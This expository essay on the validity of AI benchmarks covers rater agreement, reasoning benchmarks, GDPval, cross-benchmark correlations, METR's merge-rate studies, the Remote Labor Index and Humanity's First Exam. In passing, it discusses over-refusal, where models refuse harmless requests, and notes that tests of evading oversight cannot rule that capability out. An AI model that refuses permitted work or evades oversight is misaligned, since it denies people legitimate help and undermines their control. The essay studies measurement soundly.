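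Those figures look better than they are. The agreement index, $r_{WG}$, compares the variance of the ratings for an item, $s^2$, with the variance expected if raters chose among all the levels at random:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With six equally likely levels, $\sigma^2$ is 2.92. If three people can tell that an item is a 3 or a 4 but each tosses a coin to decide which, the average variance is 0.25 and the index is about 0.91. A value of 0.83 corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.7 of a level. The raters could therefore distinguish an easy item from a very hard one, but the index is weak evidence that they could distinguish neighbouring levels. The raters had also helped carry out the research, so another team using the rubrics might agree less.

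Further checks support GPT-4o's ratings. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, the ratings hardly changed, according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human ratings nearly as well as GPT-4o did.

The team also tested whether the ratings could predict which items a model would get right. A classifier given only an item's ratings and how guessable it was gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time, averaged over 15 models. On benchmarks left out of its training, the figure was 75%. Using a single rating of overall difficulty instead gave 73% on the first test and 70% on the left-out benchmarks. The separate scales therefore contain useful information, but on an unfamiliar benchmark most of their predictive power may come from general difficulty.

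### Benchmarks said to measure reasoning

Zhou and colleagues use a benchmark's ratings to check whether it is sensitive and specific. A benchmark is sensitive if its items cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure. It is specific if its items make few demands on other abilities. A set of Chinese civil service exam questions that researchers use to test logical reasoning is not specific, because it also makes considerable demands on nearly all the other abilities.

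The supplement applies the scales to 12 benchmarks that people have used to argue that language models can or cannot reason. The benchmarks differ greatly in how much reasoning they require.

| Benchmark | Typical reasoning level | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | About 1 | Little |
| GSM8K | Low | Little |
| MATH500 (part of MATH) | 2 to 3 | Mathematical knowledge |
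| GPQA | About 3 | Expert scientific knowledge |
| Big-Bench Extra Hard (varied puzzles) | 3 to 4 | Length and unfamiliar tasks |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad-style problems) | Mostly 4 | Mathematical knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (six olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Mathematical knowledge and length |

GPQA is the clearest case of a score that people read too broadly. Developers often report it as a test of reasoning, although it was not mainly presented as one. Its items make their highest demands on knowledge, by a margin too large to be explained by rating error. GPQA Diamond is harder than the full set because it requires more knowledge. Its reasoning demands are rated slightly lower, but that difference is within the ratings' uncertainty.

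The ratings also explain how one model can seem to reason well on one benchmark and badly on another. Suppose a model solves 98% of items at level 2, 90% at level 3, 40% at level 4 and 10% at level 5. On a benchmark with 80% of its items at level 2 and 20% at level 3, it scores 96%. On a benchmark with 20% at level 3, 60% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, it scores 44%. In practice, a small DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that a single model can score above 90% on undemanding "reasoning" tests and below 15% on demanding ones.

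Benchmark makers can make items harder without requiring better reasoning, for example by combining many easy steps. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, and the shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the three-disc puzzle (7 moves) 99% of the time, but the ten-disc puzzle (1,023 moves) only 36% of the time.

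Shojaee and colleagues tested models on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and took the sudden drop in scores on larger puzzles as evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to volume, because the ratings for reasoning stay in the middle of the scale. Their explanation depends on treating length as separate from reasoning. Someone who counts carrying out a long plan without error as part of reasoning could accept all the ratings and still consider the puzzles a fair test. The scales can show what a benchmark demands, but its users still have to decide which of those demands belong to the capability.

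### Whether any benchmark can measure general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no such repair could turn a benchmark into a measure of general ability. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a final door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

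The main examples Raji and colleagues use are ImageNet and GLUE. Researchers presented ImageNet as a measure of progress in recognising objects in general, and GLUE, a collection of tests of English, as a measure of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that any dataset is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". Its makers collect particular material at a particular time, choose what counts as a correct answer, and combine the results into one number.

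They also object to how researchers choose the tasks. To measure general language ability, researchers would need a theory of what that ability consists of and would need to pick tasks that represent each part. In practice, researchers often use datasets that are already available. The review by Bean and colleagues supports this criticism, since it found convenience sampling in at least 27% of later benchmarks.

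Raji and colleagues do not reject benchmarks altogether. They point out that shared tests first became popular for narrow practical tasks, such as transcribing speech. For those tasks, a developer could check whether the test recordings resembled the ones the system would have to transcribe. There is no comparable way to check whether a set of items resembles "general understanding".

One possible reply is that a finite sample can represent a much larger set. A pollster can estimate the views of millions of voters from a thousand interviews if there is a list of voters and everyone on it has a known chance of being chosen. On this view, the trouble with a benchmark of general ability is that nobody can list the tasks it is supposed to represent, not that it is finite. A benchmark of tasks from a defined domain could avoid this problem if its users limit their claims to that domain.

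### Sampling from a defined domain

Occupations are one such domain, because governments already list them and the activities they involve. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. The tasks cover most of the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work.

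This design makes it much clearer to users what a score represents. If a model's work matched a professional's on 60% of the tasks, a developer could reasonably claim that it "matched experienced professionals on 60% of a set of tasks from 44 US occupations", but not that it "can do 60% of jobs", because a job consists of many tasks and the benchmark covers only some jobs.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks, including work from 36 occupations that GDPval does not cover, such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The new tasks are also longer. An expert would need an estimated median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval, and the median number of reference files is six instead of one. A model that does well on GDPval might do worse on such tasks, so a capability claim based on GDPval should mention the length of the work as well as the occupations.

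Patwardhan and colleagues released 220 of their tasks to the public, an average of five for each of the 44 occupations. These tasks can support a claim about the occupations as a group, but hardly any claim about accountants or nurses alone. If a model succeeded on four of the five tasks for one occupation, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 38% to 96%.

A claim about the economy also requires weighting the tasks, for example by wages. Suppose that half the tasks come from occupations that earn 20% of all wages, and that a model succeeds on 90% of these and on 50% of the others. Its score is 70%, but its success rate weighted by wages is 58%. If professionals chose tasks that were easy to hand over as a set of files, both figures would be weak evidence of how well the model handles work that depends on meeting clients or noticing a problem nobody has mentioned.

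The approach is much less suitable for showing that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. Even if a test of evading oversight included every method its makers could think of, a model might still succeed with another. A low score would then support only the claim that the model failed at the methods tested, under the test conditions.

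## Comparing benchmark scores with other evidence of capability

The models that score highest on a reasoning benchmark may not be the ones that reason best, even if the benchmark's labels are correct and its items look like reasoning problems. To check, an auditor has to compare the scores with other measurements of the same models. Scores should correlate more closely with other measures of the same capability (convergent validity) than with measures of different capabilities (discriminant validity). They should also predict how models perform outside the test (predictive validity).

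### Convergent and discriminant checks

A high correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure reasoning if both are multiple-choice exams, because the same guessing skills may raise scores on both. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this problem by measuring each of several traits with each of several methods and comparing the correlations. For example, a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark might have either of these invented sets of correlations with three other benchmarks.

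| Compared with | If capability matters most | If format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, written answers | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Knowledge, written answers | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With the second set, the claim that the benchmark measures reasoning would be hard to defend, because its scores depend more on format than on subject.

Noise can also make two good benchmarks disagree. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the reliabilities of two sets of scores, meaning how closely each set would correlate with a repeat of itself. If the underlying capabilities correlate at $\rho$, the expected correlation between the scores is

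$$\rho\sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

Two benchmarks that measure exactly the same capability would correlate at only 0.6 if each had a reliability of 0.6. An auditor should therefore run each benchmark at least twice before concluding from a low correlation that the two measure different capabilities.

### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted these checks for 56 existing benchmarks. Seventeen were meant to measure capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 concerned safety, such as social bias or the refusal of harmful requests. The team tested 53 models from 31 model families on up to 1,000 items per benchmark. Benchmark makers describe their aims in many ways, so the team gave each benchmark one of 11 shared labels, such as "reasoning" or "bias".

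The team dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models barely outscored the typical one. It dropped four more after comparing its rankings of models with those from the HELM leaderboard. The average rank correlation with HELM was only 0.25 on those four, which required free-text answers that exactly matched the key, compared with 0.74 on ten other shared benchmarks. HELM's prompts included worked examples and the team's did not, which probably changed how models formatted their answers. The main analyses used the remaining 48 benchmarks.

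Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A word like "bias" can cover several unrelated problems, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. Still, a good score on one bias benchmark gives a developer little reason to expect a good score on another.

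The capability benchmarks did worse on the discriminant check. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with those on other reasoning benchmarks. Only the summarisation rankings were distinct from the rest.

An analysis of individual items gave the same result. For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted one item response model with a single ability per AI model and another with a separate ability for each benchmark. It then measured how often each version gave a success a higher probability than a failure on held-out answers. Separate abilities raised this figure by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

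The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing refusal benchmarks with over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark have a strong negative correlation that a single ability cannot represent.

Format also had a strong effect. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did. When the team classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, a shared label no longer helped to predict agreement. However, if language models graded mostly the refusal benchmarks, the analysis could not fully separate format from subject. The bias benchmarks provide clearer evidence. A benchmark's scores for gender bias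 agreed more closely with its own scores for racial bias than with other benchmarks' scores for gender bias.

### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

Desai and colleagues also tested whether another label would suit particular benchmarks better. Their relabelling statistic is the benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks under the proposed label, minus its average correlation with the others under its current label, ignoring the signs of the correlations:

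$$T = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{proposed}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{current}}.$$

A positive value favours the proposed label. Two bias benchmarks failed the test.

| Benchmark | Current label | Proposed label | $T$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy score | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |

The test items may explain this. A BBQ item might contain only the statement that Maria and John often go to the gym together and the question of which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage gives no way to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In DecodingTrust-Fair, models use details that include race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and differences between groups lower the score. A model with more knowledge of real inequalities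 may predict larger differences and so score worse.

By contrast, OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, kept its label against all three capabilities the team proposed, with $T$ values from −0.62 to −0.52.

The result for BBQ matters most in practice, because its accuracy score is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new model. The study is good evidence that this score rises with capability, but weaker evidence that BBQ measures reasoning in particular, since the study could hardly distinguish reasoning from knowledge. The case against DecodingTrust-Fair is less secure, because the team proposed the new label after seeing the benchmark's correlations with knowledge benchmarks, then tested the proposal on the same correlations. The test therefore probably overstates the evidence for the new label.

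### Removing the general factor

Many of these correlations may have a single cause, which is that larger and better-trained models tend to do better at almost everything. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if the benchmarks test no specific skill in common. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their discriminant checks do not account for this general factor, and they suggest removing it in future work.

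The method starts with the first principal component of the benchmarks' correlations, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This gives each model a value $g$ on the general factor. The researcher predicts each benchmark's scores from $g$ and keeps the residuals, the amounts by which models did better or worse than predicted. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between two benchmarks, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are their correlations with $g$, then the correlation between their residuals is

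$$r_{12\cdot g} = \frac{r_{12} - \lambda_1\lambda_2}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda_1^2)(1-\lambda_2^2)}}.$$

Suppose that two reasoning benchmarks and a knowledge benchmark each correlate at 0.85 with a general factor, $g$. The reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.75 with the knowledge benchmark. Controlling for $g$ reduces these correlations to 0.46 and 0.10, so the reasoning benchmarks share something beyond $g$ that the knowledge benchmark mostly lacks.

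The choice of benchmarks affects the result. If most of them tested reasoning, $g$ would largely measure reasoning, and removing it would remove what the researcher was looking for. Using the same number of benchmarks for each capability reduces this problem, and so does calculating $g$ without the two benchmarks being compared. Residuals are also noisier than scores, so 53 models, some of them closely related, may be too few for a precise answer.

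Any set of benchmarks whose scores all correlate positively will produce a general factor, so finding one does not show that models have a single general ability. For example, the numbers of dentists and bakeries in towns are correlated because large towns have more of both, although dentistry and baking require different skills. Among AI models, the amount of computing power and data used in training could similarly link unrelated skills.

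The factor also describes only differences between models. If no model could plan, planning would contribute nothing to the factor, and even the model with the highest $g$ would be unable to plan. Equally, the factor is not evidence against a general ability, because a single underlying ability would produce the same pattern. An experiment could provide better evidence, for example by training a model on one skill and checking whether unrelated skills improve.

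The same issue arises within a single benchmark when its maker adds up scores on different kinds of items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends item factor analysis, which checks whether results on the items vary together closely enough to justify one overall score. This requires each model's result on every item, but developers often publish only totals. To show that sharing such data is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

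### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Agreement between benchmarks cannot show that any of them predicts useful work. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has twice compared automated test results for code with human judgements of whether the code was usable in a project.

The first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. For each task, the researchers judged whether the project could merge one AI agent's patch into its main code without substantial extra work, then compared this judgement with the test results. The early-2025 agents often wrote code that worked but was not ready to use because it lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written in other ways. A reader quoted in *METR Research Update*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned against taking the exact figures too seriously.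 With 18 tasks, an observed rate of 50% would have a 95% interval from about 29% to 71%.

In the larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The Decoder reported that many of the patches they would have rejected did not fix the underlying problem, so the faults were not just stylistic.

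Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR adjusted the acceptance rate for AI patches based on how often maintainers accepted human-written ones. For example, if maintainers accepted 70% of the human patches and 35% of the AI patches, the adjusted rate for AI would be 50%.

METR did not send the maintainers any patches that had failed the tests. It assumed the maintainers would have rejected them all, partly because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. OpenAI's later audit found that dozens of unfair tests had survived that screening, so the maintainers might have accepted some of the failed patches. That would narrow the gap between the benchmark score and the overall merge rate. The finding about patches that passed does not depend on METR's assumption.

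*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, daily.dev's summary of the study, reports that the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. The merge rate may also have risen more slowly than the score, though the evidence for this is weaker. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing patches, an increase in the score from 40% to 60% would raise the merge rate only from 20% to 30%. Slower growth in percentage points would therefore not by itself show that passing patches had become worse.

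The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally receive comments and revise the patch, so METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability. The benchmark score is a poor estimate of how much of the agents' code a project could use without revision. It could still rank agents correctly if maintainers would accept a similar share of each agent's passing patches.

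### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on whole freelance projects instead of single code changes. The benchmark has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the finished product a paid professional delivered. Half the projects took the professional more than 11 hours.

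Three judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The judges agreed about 94% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because they rejected nearly everything. Two judges who each accepted a random 4% of projects would agree on 92%. Measuring agreement again would be more informative now that the best agents succeed more often. For an agent whose work judges accept 41% of the time, chance agreement is only about 52%.

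In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

These results are far below the same models' exam scores. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, about 75 points higher. This gap would refute a claim that GPQA shows how much professional work a model can do. It does not refute the narrower claim that GPQA measures scientific knowledge, because a freelance project requires much more than that.

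Project length alone could explain a large gap between exam and project scores, as puzzle length could explain the drop in scores on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Suppose a project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent completes each one independently with probability $p$. It completes the project with probability $p^{50}$. A success rate of 2.5% corresponds to $p = 92.9\%$, and a rate of 41.3% to $p = 98.2\%$. An agent that was already good at each step would therefore have failed nearly every project in 2025, and a modest improvement at each step would let it finish many more. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but the example shows how a high exam score and a low project score can both be accurate.

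Scores on many benchmarks have risen with each generation of models, and any two scores that rise over time will correlate, so the rapid narrowing of the gap also does not prove that exam scores predict performance at work. A better test would compare models released at about the same time and check whether those with higher exam scores complete more projects.

An exam that predicts project success well across all models may predict it poorly among the leading ones if they all score close to 100%. Suppose exam scores and project success correlate at 0.9 across models of every size, but the standard deviation of exam scores among leading models is only 30% as large. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation among the leading models would fall to about 0.53. The weaker correlation would then mean that the exam had become too easy to separate the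 leading models from each other, though it might still separate them from weaker models.

### Humanity's First Exam

A model's usefulness for work also depends on whether it succeeds every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this for Google DeepMind with 544 simple prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related tasks. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam.

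The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. A stricter measure requires a model to answer each of the four prompts in a family correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers, as Faisal explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

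If a model had a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, independently of its other answers, it would pass only 61% of families ($0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$). The leading models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. This matters to users because they can more easily avoid or double-check a known type of difficult task than guard against errors that might occur anywhere.

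The team kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers considered such a failure absurd. This makes the exam harder than a random sample of simple questions, so the 85.8% does not estimate how consistently models handle everyday questions in general. Selecting for failures also risks collecting items with wrong answer keys, as other benchmarks built this way have done. To guard against that, the team included only original prompts that at least three of four human raters answered correctly.

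Faisal reports that those raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' scores. This does not show that people are less consistent. A person who made mistakes at random 9.2% of the time would pass only about 21% of families, but one who was confused by the same few prompts every time would pass many more. Comparing consistency would require people to answer the related prompts repeatedly, as the models did.

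The exam measures visual perception as well as consistency. Images accompany 316 of the 544 prompts, and errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model with poor vision but very consistent text answers would get a low score. Separate scores for text and image prompts would show whether a low score comes from general inconsistency or from trouble with images.

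### Whether rankings are enough

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the theorem on single labels, argues that benchmarks can be useful even when their scores are not meaningful measurements. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts many of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks reward gaming and that scores give a distorted picture of what models can do. In his view, benchmarks still drove progress because rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do.

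His main evidence comes from image recognition. Models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. An engineer choosing between two designs could therefore rely on the ranking without knowing what an accuracy of 80% meant.

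Some of the evidence from language models supports him. Correcting faulty answer keys usually changes scores more than rankings, and the capability benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared mostly ranked models similarly. METR's results are also compatible with his argument, since scores can be twice the merge rate for every agent and still rank the agents correctly.

But a ranking is useful only if people know what it measures. BBQ's accuracy score may rank models consistently, but a buyer who wants the least biased model could end up choosing the one that reasons best. Ranking models by how often they refuse harmful requests gives nearly the reverse order of ranking them by how often they answer harmless ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that scores alone support comparisons only on the particular problem tested. To claim that one model is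 better at a broader task, researchers also need evidence that the benchmark represents that task and that the result holds on other relevant benchmarks. ImageNot provides such evidence for image recognition, but the safety benchmarks in the 56-benchmark study often contradict one another.

Hardt doubts that rankings of general-purpose models are as stable as model rankings were in the ImageNet era. Developers now train models on different data, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures performance after the additional training, whereas most customers use models as supplied.

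When a leaderboard orders models by their average rank across tasks, adding new models can also reverse the order of two models already on it. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join, and both come between B and A on the third task but last on the others. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks would avoid this reversal, but the result would then depend on how widely scores vary on each task.

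The newest results also suggest that leading models rank differently on different kinds of tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. On Humanity's First Exam, it passed 73.7% of families and placed outside the top five, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. This is only weak evidence because the two comparisons use different versions of OpenAI's model, but a customer would be unwise to substitute one ranking for the other.

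Hardt's argument is therefore strongest for developers who compare similar models on one well-defined task. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to use a model at all. For example, a project that plans to merge AI-written patches without review needs to know how many would be unacceptable, and even a perfect ranking of the available agents would not provide that number.
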